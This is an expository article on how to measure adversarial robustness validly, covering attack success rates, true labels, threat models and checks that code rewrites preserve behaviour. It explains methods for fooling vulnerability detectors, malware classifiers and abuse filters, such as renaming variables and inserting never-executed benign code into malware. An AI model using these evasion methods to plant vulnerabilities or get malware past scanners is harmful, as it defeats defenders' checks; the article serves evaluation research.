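# Validity of adversarial robustness evaluations

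## What a successful attack is meant to show

An adversarial robustness evaluation measures how often a machine-learning model goes wrong when someone deliberately alters its inputs. The practice grew out of work on image classifiers, starting in 2013, that found a change too small for a person to notice could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers now run the same kind of test on models that read text, models that look for faults in computer programs, and chat assistants. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered so that the model gives a wrong answer. The change is the *perturbation*, and an *attack* is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples.

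### How an attack finds its examples

Take a model that reads a function in the programming language C and answers "vulnerable" or "safe". Here is a function for it to judge:

```c
int get(int *items, unsigned count, unsigned i)
{
    if (i < count)
        return items[i];
    return -1;
}
```

The array `items` holds `count` numbers, at positions 0 to `count` − 1. The function returns the number at position `i` if there is one, and −1 otherwise. It never reads outside the array, so "safe" is the right answer. Suppose the model gives that answer with 93% confidence.

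A *black-box* attack can only send inputs to the target model and read its outputs. It renames a variable such as `items`, sends the new version, and checks how the model's confidence changed. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes one such attack, ALERT. A language model proposes names that would fit the surrounding code. ALERT then ranks the function's variables by how much each one matters to the prediction, starts with the most important, and picks the name that lowers the target model's confidence in the correct answer. If the model still answers correctly, ALERT moves to the next variable. When it runs out of variables, it uses a genetic algorithm, which combines renamings and keeps the promising ones. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five attacks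 and found that their averages ranged from about 160 queries per program to more than 1,900.

An attacker with access to a model's internals has less need to guess. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) use the gradient of the model's output with respect to a variable's name to find the replacement most likely to move the output towards the answer the attacker wants. One model they attacked, which suggests names for functions, had labelled a sorting function "sort" with 98.54% confidence. After they renamed `array` to `ttypes`, it answered "contains" with 99.97% confidence.

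Two figures summarise a run of such attempts. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs the model first got right for which the attack finds an alteration that makes it go wrong. (Du and colleagues skip the programs a model misclassifies to begin with, and this is common practice.) *Robust accuracy* has all the test inputs in its denominator. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it as the fraction on which the model is correct under every perturbation in a permitted set. Nobody can try every perturbation on a model of realistic size, so in practice evaluators report the fraction that survived the attacks they ran. That is an upper bound, since a better attack might bring it down. For the same inputs and the same attack, the two figures are linked:

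robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In Bunzel's (2026) survey, *VanillaBench*, the most robust model for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. The attack success rate, measured over the images the model classified correctly before the attack, is therefore about 20%.

### The assumption about the true label

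Both figures count wrong answers, so they depend on what the right answer is. The *true label* of an input is the answer that a competent judge, or the task's definition, gives for it, regardless of the model's output. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the judge as a labelling oracle O, which assigns any input x either a label or a special symbol meaning "un-labelable". If the task is to read handwritten digits, a meaningless smear gets the symbol.

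With f(x) for the model's answer, the broadest definition of an adversarial example is an input x* that someone has created so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). This is the definition one would want, but it is awkward to use, because somebody has to supply O's verdict on every altered input. Researchers therefore adopted a substitute with two conditions. Starting from an input x that the model gets right:

- the answer changed: f(x*) ≠ f(x);
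- the perturbation is small: the distance between x* and x is at most some limit ε.

O no longer appears because any perturbation within the limit is assumed to leave the true label unchanged, so that O(x*) = O(x). Tramèr and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Croce and colleagues rely on it too, using limits from the literature that are meant to preserve the label. The assumption can fail even for images, and Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. For code, where "small" has no obvious meaning, Du and colleagues replace the distance with rules. The altered program must follow the language's syntax and do exactly what the original did.

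Renaming `items` to `queue` throughout the function doesn't change what the program does. The function is still safe, so a model that switches its answer to "vulnerable" is wrong. Changing `<` to `<=` is a smaller edit, since it adds only one character, but it makes the function read one place past the end of the array when `i` equals `count`, which is a textbook vulnerability. A model that switches to "vulnerable" after this edit is correct, but the switch still counts as a successful attack under the two-condition definition.

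Some models are built to detect this edit. *Learning Off-By-One Mistakes* (Sellik, van Paridon and colleagues, 2021) trained detectors on about 1.6 million Java methods, half of which had been made faulty on purpose by changing a boundary comparison. On a balanced test set, the best detector caught 84% of the faulty methods, and 85% of the methods it flagged were faulty. Whether `<` or `<=` is correct depends on the surrounding code. In a real bug the paper cites from Gson, a Java library, the programmer had written `<` where `<=` was needed.

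The `<=` version is also a fair test question, provided its label in the answer key is "vulnerable". A *valid example* is an altered input whose true label the evaluator knows and scores against. That label may differ from the original input's.

The true label also depends on the task. Changing the names in a safe function cannot make it vulnerable. It is less clear that a correct English summary of the function would stay correct, and Du and colleagues report the objection that very different names may deserve a different summary.

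### Broken, relabelled and unfamiliar inputs

An altered input can be *broken*. If an attack renames `items` in the function's first line but not in its body, no compiler will accept the result. The function then has no behaviour, so there is no answer to whether it is vulnerable. The oracle can return "un-labelable", but the model has to pick one of its two outputs, and its choice is not evidence of anything.

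It can also be *relabelled*, as in the `<=` example. The question is still a good one, but its correct answer has changed and the answer key still gives the old one. This is not rare. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) implemented 39 code changes that earlier papers had published as behaviour-preserving, and found by manual checking that 23 of them altered behaviour. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports that people gave the dataset's label to 71.86% of altered texts, compared with 88.78% of the originals.

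Each broken or relabelled input scored as a successful attack adds to the count of wrong answers without showing that the model answered wrongly. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Relabelling can also cause the opposite error. If the attack introduces `<=` and this makes the input unsafe, a model that still answers "safe" is wrong but is scored as having withstood the attack. The reported figure is therefore no longer a bound in either direction, because a weak search makes the model look too robust and bad inputs may make it look too fragile.

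*Unfamiliar* inputs raise a different problem. Yang and colleagues show an example in which MHM, an older attack, renames the variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. If `items` were renamed the same way, the function would still compile, behave as before and be safe. A model that answered "vulnerable" would be wrong, and the error should be counted, but it is unclear what the error is evidence of.

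*Naturalness* is how closely an altered input resembles something a person would write or something that occurs in practice. An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike the data the model was trained on or is meant to handle. Unnatural inputs are often out-of-distribution, but an input can have one property without the other. Ordinary COBOL is natural but out-of-distribution for a model trained only on Java. Code with machine-scrambled names doesn't look like something a person would write, but a malware scanner may encounter it every day.

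Whether unfamiliarity matters depends on the claim, and especially on the *threat model*, which states who is attacking, what they want and what they can change. Someone trying to get malicious code past an automatic scanner can use any names they like, so a success rate that includes absurd names is a fair measure of that danger. The same rate is weak evidence that the scanner will fail on its customers' everyday code. It is even weaker evidence that the model does not understand programs, because *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) points out that renaming variables affects human comprehension too.

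This choice can greatly change the measured success rate. Du and colleagues tested two attacks on one vulnerability detector and measured a success rate of 57.12% for MHM, which picks replacement names at random, and 4.23% for ALERT, which looks for names that fit. They suggest that part of MHM's success may come from out-of-distribution inputs. Both rates can be correct counts, but they measure different things.

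### Correcting the rate for invalid successes

The *valid attack success rate* counts only valid examples. Suppose the model first got N inputs right, the attack booked S successes, and V of those were valid. Then V/N = (S/N) × (V/S), or in words:

valid attack success rate = raw attack success rate × share of successes that are valid

The calculation is simple, but it is easy to use the wrong share. The correct one is the share of successful alterations that preserve the true label, which can be far lower than the share among all the alterations tried. This is because an attack keeps whatever changes the model's answer, and a good model changes its answer when the true label changes. In an invented example, two detectors each face 1,000 altered functions whose originals they judged correctly, and 100 of the alterations have changed the true label without anyone noticing.

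| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers among the 100 relabelled functions | 100 | 20 |
| Changed answers among the 900 others | 18 | 72 |
| Raw attack success rate | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| Share of successes that are valid | 15.3% | 78.3% |
| Valid attack success rate | 1.8% | 7.2% |

On the 900 functions whose true label held, nine-tenths of the test set, A makes 18 mistakes and B makes 72. A still has the worse raw rate because it spots all 100 real changes, and the raw rate counts those correct answers as mistakes. B misses 80 of the 100 changes, but neither the raw rate nor the rate on the 900 functions counts these misses as mistakes.

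Detector A is more plausible than it may look. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) gave language models pairs of short Python programs and asked whether the two were equivalent. Some pairs differed only by changes that preserve behaviour, such as renaming a variable. Others also included a change that alters behaviour, such as flipping a comparison, and the researchers ran tests to confirm which pairs were equivalent. The best model was right on 99.69% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, on 67.93%. Comparing two programs is easier than judging one alone, so the figures do not carry over directly. Still, relabelled inputs are most likely to count against models that read code well.

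Published corrections to attack success rates can be drastic. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran automatic attacks on language models and then filtered the results. On sentences from film reviews, an attack called TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms, had a raw success rate of 95.38%, which fell to 8.97% after filtering. This drop overstates how many examples were invalid, although the paper's abstract can be read as saying that about nine in ten were. Automatic filters removed 60 to 80% of the examples, for failing to fool two other models or for changing more than 15% of the words, and neither makes an example invalid. Only the later removals, based on human judgments, bear on validity. Of the examples left, the researchers removed 30 to 40% because the judges could not agree on a label, and 20 to 30% because the label they agreed on was no longer the original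 one.

The same multiplication applies when the doubt is about the model's output. Tests of whether a prompt can trick a chat assistant into giving harmful help often use another language model to judge whether the output is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects the reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm.

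The identity describes only the attack as it was run. An attack usually stops at its first success. If it had rejected an invalid alteration and kept searching, it might have found a valid one for the same input. A search that enforces the *constraints* (the rules an altered input must satisfy to count) can therefore reach a higher valid rate than filtering afterwards would suggest.

### What people decide with these figures

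Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that people routinely use attack success rates to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a safety measure worked, or that a new attack beats an old one. If the measurement is flawed, these comparisons are valid only if the flaw affects both sides in the same way. The two detectors above show how easily a flaw can affect the two sides differently.

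Defences also tend to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 defended image classifiers from RobustBench's public leaderboard with ordinary models. On the leaderboard's largest track, the defended models' accuracy on unaltered images averaged 7.6 percentage points below that of undefended models of the same or similar design. An organisation that accepts such a loss in exchange for robust accuracy needs the reported robust accuracy to be valid.

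The effects measured in current work on code are small enough that a small share of invalid rewrites could explain them. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, rewrote software repositories without changing their behaviour and then had coding agents fix reported bugs in them. They chose the rewrites at random rather than searching for the worst case. The share of bugs fixed fell by at most 6.7 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. The ranking of models by robustness changed with the agent software. If an agent normally fixes two bugs in three, it would also show a drop of 6.7 points if one rewritten repository in ten had become impossible to repair. Mahmud and colleagues have good evidence against that explanation, because they had applied each of their 14 kinds of rewrite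 to three projects with nearly 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before.

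## Deciding which altered inputs count as a fair test

To report a defensible attack success rate, an evaluator should first write down the claim the rate is meant to support. "Someone could slip vulnerable code past this scanner" and "this scanner works on our customers' code" are both claims about robustness, but they require different test inputs. For both, the evaluator has to know each input's true label. The other constraints depend on who supplies the input, what they need it to do, and who else will look at it, all of which follow from the claim.

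*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the usual limit on perturbation size to work on image classifiers, where it served as the labelling shortcut described in the previous section. The researchers who proposed it meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, but later papers on defences treated it as a description of attackers. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example.

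### What the attacker has to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by whether they must start from a given input and by what the altered input must still do.

| What the attacker may submit | Starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a change no person can detect | Given | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation: any change that leaves the content recognisable | Given | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
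| Non-suspicious input: anything a person would take for a real input | Attacker's choice | Disguise worn past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Content-constrained input: anything that carries a required message or function | Attacker's choice | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | Attacker's choice | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the boxing example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view match to people who have not paid, and an automated system looks for copies of the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. The viewers notice but don't care, because they are colluding with the pirate. An evaluation that excluded every visible alteration would miss the attacks pirates use. In the disguise example, the guards work for the defender, so the attacker has to worry about appearances.

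Gilmer and colleagues also tried visible changes on a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood many attacks that used small changes. Altering only background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also worked, and took a median of only six queries. The true label is clear in both cases, so these are valid examples, but an evaluation limited to small changes would have excluded them.

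The meaning of a success rate depends on whether the attacker can choose which input to start from. Suppose an attack works on 10% of vulnerable functions. An attacker who has to hide one particular function has a 10% chance of success, while one who can use any of ten different vulnerabilities has about a 65% chance that at least one gets through, if the outcomes are independent. The second attacker may not need to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for a mistake. Defences that reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs make this easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this argument in the paper, arguing that security also depends on how easily attackers can find an error and how reliably they can repeat it.

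### When the altered input has to be a real object

Many models take a description of an object as input rather than the object itself. DREBIN, a detector of Android malware, uses a *feature vector*, a long list of yes-or-no entries recording whether an app requests a given permission, contains a given web address, and so on. An attacker can easily work out which entries to flip, but still has to build an app that runs on a phone and has the new feature vector.

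That may be impossible. To flip the entry for a particular system call, the attacker must insert the call, give it valid parameters and import the code it depends on. Those additions can flip other entries. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these *side-effect features*. If z is the original app, T(z) the altered one and φ the function that turns an app into its feature vector, then

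φ(T(z)) = φ(z) + δ + η

where δ is the change the attack wanted and η is the side effect. There may be no working app for which η is zero, and η can push the model's score in either direction. A similar problem arises for detectors that read the sequence of system calls a program makes. According to *Tarallo* (2025), an attacker can only add calls to the sequence, because deleting or modifying existing ones would break the program. Images mostly escape the problem, since any grid of permitted pixel values is an image.

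Pierazzi and colleagues set out four kinds of constraint that anyone designing an attack on real objects should define in advance:

- *Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- *Preserved semantics* means that the altered object gives the same results as the original on every test in a chosen suite. The definition relies on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike.
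- *Plausibility* means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the automatic cleaning a defender is likely to apply, such as deleting unused code, leaves the altered object as it was.

The preprocessing constraint is too strict if taken literally, because image compression changes almost every image. It should instead require that the model still make an error after preprocessing. The four criteria have nevertheless remained in use, and *REPLICANT* (2026) applies them to attacks on malware detectors.

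Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack to meet all four. It copies pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one, behind conditions that are always false but hard for an automatic analyser to resolve. The copied code never runs, so the malware behaves as before, but DREBIN still picks up the harmless features. They started from malicious apps that the detector had caught, 5,330 for DREBIN and 4,108 for a hardened version. Every altered app they managed to build evaded detection, but this 100% success rate excludes apps on which their code-analysis software crashed. The exclusion is reasonable if the crashes come from bugs in a research prototype, as they argue, but readers need to know about it.

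The hardened version relies on more features, so an attacker has to change more of them to evade it. It looks considerably safer by that count, but the attack only had to copy in more code. This usually took under 100 seconds per app, and the resulting apps looked much like those that had evaded the ordinary version. A limit on the number of changed features can therefore admit feature vectors that match no app and exclude apps that an attacker could easily build.

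Showing that the altered apps still work is harder. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and ran theirs on an emulator, which they describe as a smoke test that could not explore every path. *DroidBreaker* (2026) points to incomplete functionality tests in earlier work and calls the problem of keeping altered apps functional far from solved. *Phantomware* (2026) also notes that a detector might correctly flag every working variant of a piece of malware, in which case no attack can succeed. This is a logical possibility, not evidence of how often it happens. Still, because a successful attack may not exist, the evaluator shouldn't relax the constraints just to make a failed search succeed.

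Tabular data has the same difficulty in a simpler form. For example, a row might describe a network connection with 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total and an average of 500 bytes per packet. An attack borrowed from image research might lower the average to 430 and leave the other two numbers unchanged, creating a row that no connection could produce. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that 33 of 53 studies considered which columns an attacker could change at all. It also cites a report in which up to 99% of generated rows broke feasibility rules.

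Repairing invalid rows after an attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In a case study of two classifiers, *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025) found that image-style attacks produced invalid rows, and that their success rate fell once the rows were made valid. But those attacks had not searched for valid rows. *CaFA* (2025) describes an attack that does. It infers rules from the data about which values can occur together, moves each altered row to one that obeys them, and counts a success only if the row complies and the model misclassifies it. It achieved a higher rate of feasible successes than earlier attacks, with less effort. Even so, a row that obeys the rules may no longer have its original true label. If an attack doubles a loan applicant's income, the row may still be possible, and the applicant may now deserve the loan.

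### Whether an altered input must look natural

Researchers disagree most about plausibility, especially in text. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that someone posting abuse online wants to get past the filter and have the abuse understood, and has no reason to hide the alteration. In the paper's example, an offensive sentence keeps its meaning after a crude alteration splits its swear word with a space and adds "peace" three times at the end. A published attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms turns the same sentence into nonsense, changing "toaster" to "wassailer".

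On a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, an attack built from such crude tricks changed the classifier's answer for 72.4% of inputs, compared with 56.8% for BERT-Attack, which picks replacement words with a language model. More importantly, the crude attack better preserved the abusive meaning. When people scored this from 0 to 2, its altered texts averaged 1.98, while BERT-Attack's averaged 0.35. A rule that favoured small, tidy edits would therefore have favoured the attack that more often destroyed the meaning. However, the test covered only one classifier, and the crude attack's settings for abusive text specified adding 180 copies of "peace". A filter that collapsed repeated words would undo much of that change, so a fair test may need to account for preprocessing even if it doesn't require altered text to look natural.

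The opposite view, that altered inputs should look natural, is older. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) objects that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so such inputs are unlikely to beat a real system. It accepts them only for training a model to be more robust. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) states that attacks must be imperceptible. The case for naturalness is strongest when a person is the final target. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) answer Chen and colleagues with the examples of fake reviews and phishing emails, since a phishing email that gets through the spam filter is useless if its recipient finds it obviously odd.

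For code, *NatGVD* (2025) argues that unnatural-looking programs are likely to be caught in manual review. Software might catch them too, since *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) examined 36 attack scenarios and found that attacks which replace names consistently produced detectably unnatural code. That is a good reason to install a naturalness check, but if none is installed, the examples it would catch should still count. Once a check is in place, attackers can search for names that pass it. Gilmer and colleagues note that many published detectors of adversarial examples failed this way, so the evaluator should attack the model and the check together.

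Another argument for using natural inputs applies even when there is no attacker. If the claim is that a model works in everyday use, inputs that never occur in everyday use are irrelevant to it.

These arguments are fairly easy to reconcile, because an abusive post doesn't have to sound as natural as a phishing email. Chen and colleagues themselves say that spam and fake news get a better response when they are fluent, and they would sacrifice fluency only where it conflicts with getting past the filter or preserving the message. Tonni and colleagues treat suspicion as a matter of degree. A review that begins "gaced with" instead of "graced with" could pass for a typing error, but "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike" could not. How much oddness to tolerate therefore depends on who reads the text and how carefully.

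Choosing the constraints according to the model's use makes success rates from different papers harder to compare. It also lets an evaluator who picks the claim after seeing the results choose constraints that make the model look more robust. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a single measurable rule helped researchers build on one another's work. But requiring every altered input to look natural would exclude the visibly altered videos that pirates use to stream boxing matches, and never requiring it would count phishing emails that fool nobody as successful attacks. It is better to settle on the claim before running the attack, and to publish the successful examples with a record of which constraints each one meets, so that others can recalculate the rate for a different claim.

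### One renamed function under three claims

Here is the faulty version of the array function from the previous section, with its variables renamed to gibberish:

```c
int get(int *vrrk, unsigned oolp, unsigned jjw)
{
    if (jjw <= oolp)
        return vrrk[jjw];
    return -1;
}
```

The function above still contains the `<=`, so its true label is "vulnerable". Suppose a detector answered "vulnerable" when the variables were called `items`, `count` and `i`, but now answers "safe". *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) explains that attacks on code typically change only names the programmer chose, because this keeps the program compilable. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) describes checks that each new name replaces the old one throughout its scope and does not clash with another. The function passes both checks.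 The detector's new answer is a mistake, but we still have to decide which claims that mistake supports.

**An unattended scanner facing an attacker.** Suppose a project automatically accepts any contribution that the detector calls safe, and someone wants to plant a vulnerability in it. If renaming variables makes the detector miss the vulnerability, that counts fully as a failure. Nobody will read the names, so requiring them to look natural would only hide a real weakness. The attack must still work after any preprocessing, however, and it fails if the project first replaces all variable names with standard ones. The evaluator should also test only vulnerable functions, because the attacker gains nothing when the detector wrongly flags a safe one. *HogVul* (2026) points out that evaluations usually mix safe and vulnerable code, although a missed vulnerability is the greater security risk.

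When human reviewers back up the scanner, whether the failure counts depends on what they read. If they read only the code the scanner flags, they will never see this function, and the situation is the same as having no reviewers. If they read every contribution, names like `vrrk` may prompt them to look closely and find the fault. In that case, the failure counts only if the reviewers also approve the function, which the evaluator can test by adding altered functions to the reviewers' normal workload.

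Counting only the altered inputs that also pass human review can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In an invented example, an attack that uses gibberish names gets 40% of vulnerable functions past the detector, but reviewers approve only 5% of those, so 2% get through overall. An attack that uses ordinary-looking names gets only 10% past the detector, but reviewers approve half of those, so 5% get through overall, two and a half times as many.

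Suppose the claim is that the detector works on the code ordinary developers write, with no attacker involved. A failure on gibberish names should then count towards the error rate only if those developers really submit such code. Some might, for example if they scan programs after an automatic tool has stripped out the original names.

Requiring natural names would not fix the test, because an attack searches for the worst name, while a developer picks a name without checking the detector's output. If one plausible name in 500 makes the detector miss a fault, a thorough attack will succeed on that function. A developer who chose among the 500 at random would trigger the miss 0.2% of the time. For this claim, the evaluator should sample names as developers use them, much as Mahmud and colleagues chose their rewrites of software repositories at random. The sample should include safe functions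 too, since false alarms also take up developers' time.

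## Checking that altered code still compiles and behaves the same

Those three claims all assume that the renamed function does exactly what it did before. Mahmud and colleagues require that, on every possible input, the original and altered programs return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same effects on anything outside them, and either both stop or both run forever. A *meaning-preserving change* to code is one that meets this definition. It doesn't change the true label in tasks where the answer depends only on what the program does, but in some tasks the answer also depends on the names.

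The definition is easy to break by accident. This C function counts the numbers in an array that are not negative:

```c
unsigned tally(const int *items, unsigned count)
{
    unsigned found = 0;
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < count; i++) {
        if (items[i] < 0)
            continue;
        found++;
    }
    return found;
}
```

### How ordinary rewrites break a program

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers that test code models by rewriting the models' inputs. Renaming appeared in 86.5% of them, dead code (code that never runs or has no effect) in 64.5%, and changes to loops, branches and statement order in 58%.

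Even renaming, which looks like the safest of these changes, can alter what a program does. Suppose a tool renames `found` to `i` everywhere. The function now has two variables called `i`, which C allows because the second exists only inside the loop, where it hides the first. The line `found++` has become `i++`, which advances the loop counter, so the function returns 0 for every array. Programmers call this *name capture*. A tool can also miss a use of the old name. Some C functions contain inline assembly, which is machine instructions written as text within the code, and Hort and colleagues found that the renaming tool in the RoPGen package did not account for it. Random edits to names are risky too. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* classifies inserting, replacing or deleting a character in a name as meaning-preserving, but deleting the `s` from `xs`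 gives `x`, which the function may already use for something else.

Dead code never runs but still has to compile, so a block copied from another program fails if it mentions a variable that doesn't exist in the new one. Code that does run but is meant to have no effect is more dangerous. Nothing uses the variable set by `int first = items[0];` at the top of `tally`, but the line reads memory outside the array if the array is empty. The papers in the review also add print statements, which change a program's behaviour under the strict definition if they print something new. A check that compares everything the program prints would catch this change, but one that compares only return values would not. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, found that adding print and log statements was among the most effective ways to fool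 models that guess who wrote a program.

To turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, the usual recipe puts the starting assignment before the loop and the update at the end of its body. Asgari and colleagues describe this exchange as guaranteed to leave a program's function unchanged. Here is the recipe applied to `tally`:

```c
    unsigned i = 0;
    while (i < count) {
        if (items[i] < 0)
            continue;
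        found++;
        i++;
    }
```

The function now hangs on the first negative number, because `continue` jumps back to the condition without reaching `i++`. Hort and colleagues report a different loop fault, in which a tool moved the declaration of `i` into the first of two loops, so `i` no longer existed in the second loop, which also used it. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* unrolls a `while` loop by placing copies of its last one or two passes after it. This is safe only if the loop would have run at least that many times and the copied lines contain no `break`, which Python forbids outside a loop.

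A tool can swap two statements if neither affects the other, but such an effect may not be visible in the text. In `read_header(f); read_body(f);` neither call assigns a variable that the other uses. But each call moves the reading position in the file, so swapping them changes what both calls read.

Rules for rewriting conditions tend to fail on a case their designer forgot. One rule in the review splits `if (a && b)` into `if (a) if (b)`. This fails when the statement has an `else`, because C attaches the `else` to the inner `if` and nothing runs when `a` is false. Swapping the two sides of `i < count && items[i] > 0` makes the program read the array before checking the index. The review also lists `b = b - 10` as an equivalent replacement for `b = -10`, which is true only if `b` was already 0. This is probably a misprint for `b -= 10`, but implementing the rule as printed will introduce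 a fault into almost every program it alters.

### How often published transformations fail

Hort and colleagues give the best available count of such faults. They found 28 publications that used 94 different transformations (rules for rewriting code automatically) that were assumed to preserve behaviour. Nineteen of the publications shared their code. The researchers selected the four repositories that worked on C or C++ and offered more than one transformation: NatGen, CodeImitator, LimitsOfML4Vuln and RoPGen. They implemented 39 transformations from these four and applied them to Devign, a collection of 27,318 functions from open-source projects, each labelled vulnerable or not vulnerable. They then read up to 20 altered functions per transformation and excluded a transformation if they found a single fault. They excluded 23 of the 39, including all those from NatGen.

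The 59% is a share of transformations, not of altered functions. A transformation that breaks one function in 20 counts the same as one that breaks all of them. The 16 that passed may also be faulty, since a rarer fault could easily be absent from 20 examples.

Some of the tools also ran on data they were not built for. CodeImitator disguises a programmer's style, and some of its transformations need a complete source file and a second file to imitate, but Devign supplies only single functions. RoPGen's renaming had to handle assembly code, which its designers may never have had in their own data. The 23 failures are therefore weak evidence against the original papers' results, but much stronger evidence that transformations need to be checked again when they are reused in another project.

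The 16 surviving transformations changed 49% of the predictions made by two vulnerability detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART. That figure is not an attack success rate, because it includes functions that the detectors had already misjudged, so some of the changed predictions must have been corrections. VulBERTa was right on 64.71% of the unaltered functions and PLBART on 61.79%, while a detector that always answered "not vulnerable" would score about 54%. The changes also ran almost equally in both directions, 25% from vulnerable to not vulnerable and 24% the other way, roughly as if the second answer were random. Taking a majority vote over each function and its rewritten versions lowered accuracy to about 51% for VulBERTa and 48% for PLBART. Because both detectors were only a little better than the 54% baseline to begin with, their 49% is a poor guide to how a better detector would behave.

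### Six checks, from parsing to proof

An evaluator can catch all of these faults with enough effort. The table lists the checks in order of increasing effort and strength. Each row gives a faulty rewrite of `tally` that the check can catch and the checks above it would probably miss.

| Check | Faulty rewrite | Why cheaper checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the code | Delete a closing brace | |
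| Compile it | Rename `items` in the first line only | The text is still grammatical C |
| Analyse scopes and name collisions | Rename `found` to `i` | Two variables called `i` are legal here |
| Run the existing tests | Turn the `for` loop into the `while` loop above | Every name refers to the right variable |
| Compare both versions on generated inputs | Change `i < count` to `i <= count - 1` | The versions differ only for an empty array, which the tests may not include |
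| Prove the versions equivalent | Change `items[i] < 0` to `-items[i] > 0` | The versions differ for one integer in about four billion |

Parsing works on a function cut out of its project, though it confirms only that the text follows the language's grammar. Compiling also catches undeclared variables and mismatched types, but it needs the project's other files, which most research datasets leave out. In Python, compiling adds little to parsing because Python looks up most names only when the program runs.

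*Scope analysis* finds which declaration each name refers to before and after the change, and checks that these links are the same. It needs no test inputs and should accompany every renaming attack. But it cannot detect a change in logic, so an edit that makes a `while` loop run forever still passes if each name refers to the same declaration as before.

*Existing tests* are the first check on what the program does. They catch the hanging loop only if one of them includes a negative number. Mahmud and colleagues say that the clean results from their three test projects are not a proof. Those tests covered one transformation at a time. For the experiment itself, they combined transformations and did not rerun the tests on each rewritten repository, reasoning that a sequence of meaning-preserving changes also preserves meaning. That holds if each change is safe in every program, but tests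 on three projects cannot establish this. One of the transformations adds an unused method to a Python class, under a name taken from the bug report. If the class already inherits a method with that name, the new one overrides it, unless the tool guards against this. The benchmark supplies tests that should pass from the start and others that should fail until the bug is fixed, and running both sets before the agent begins would expose many broken repositories.

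*Comparison on generated inputs*, or differential fuzzing, runs both versions on thousands of automatically generated inputs and looks for differences. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used it to measure how much ordinary tests miss. They had six language models simplify or speed up Python code from three standard datasets, then compared each rewrite with the original on 1,000 generated inputs for a whole program or 2,000 for a function. Of the 933 rewrites that gave a different output at least once, 202 (about 22%) had passed every existing test. Having more tests did not help, as the tests in the dataset averaging 21.2 per problem missed a slightly larger share of the faulty rewrites than those in the dataset averaging 3.0. If every rewrite that matched on the generated inputs also passed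 the existing tests, about 7% of the rewrites that passed the tests were faulty.

Generated inputs must be legal. If a fuzzer gives `tally` a `count` larger than the array's length, both versions misbehave and the comparison is meaningless. Dristi and Dwyer used input rules that GPT-4 inferred and people then checked. Fuzzing can still miss rare cases. Uniformly random 32-bit integers would hit the one value that breaks `-items[i] > 0` about once in four billion draws, although good fuzzers deliberately try extreme values. The technique is becoming easier to apply, and *DIFUZZI* (2026) offers a tool for it.

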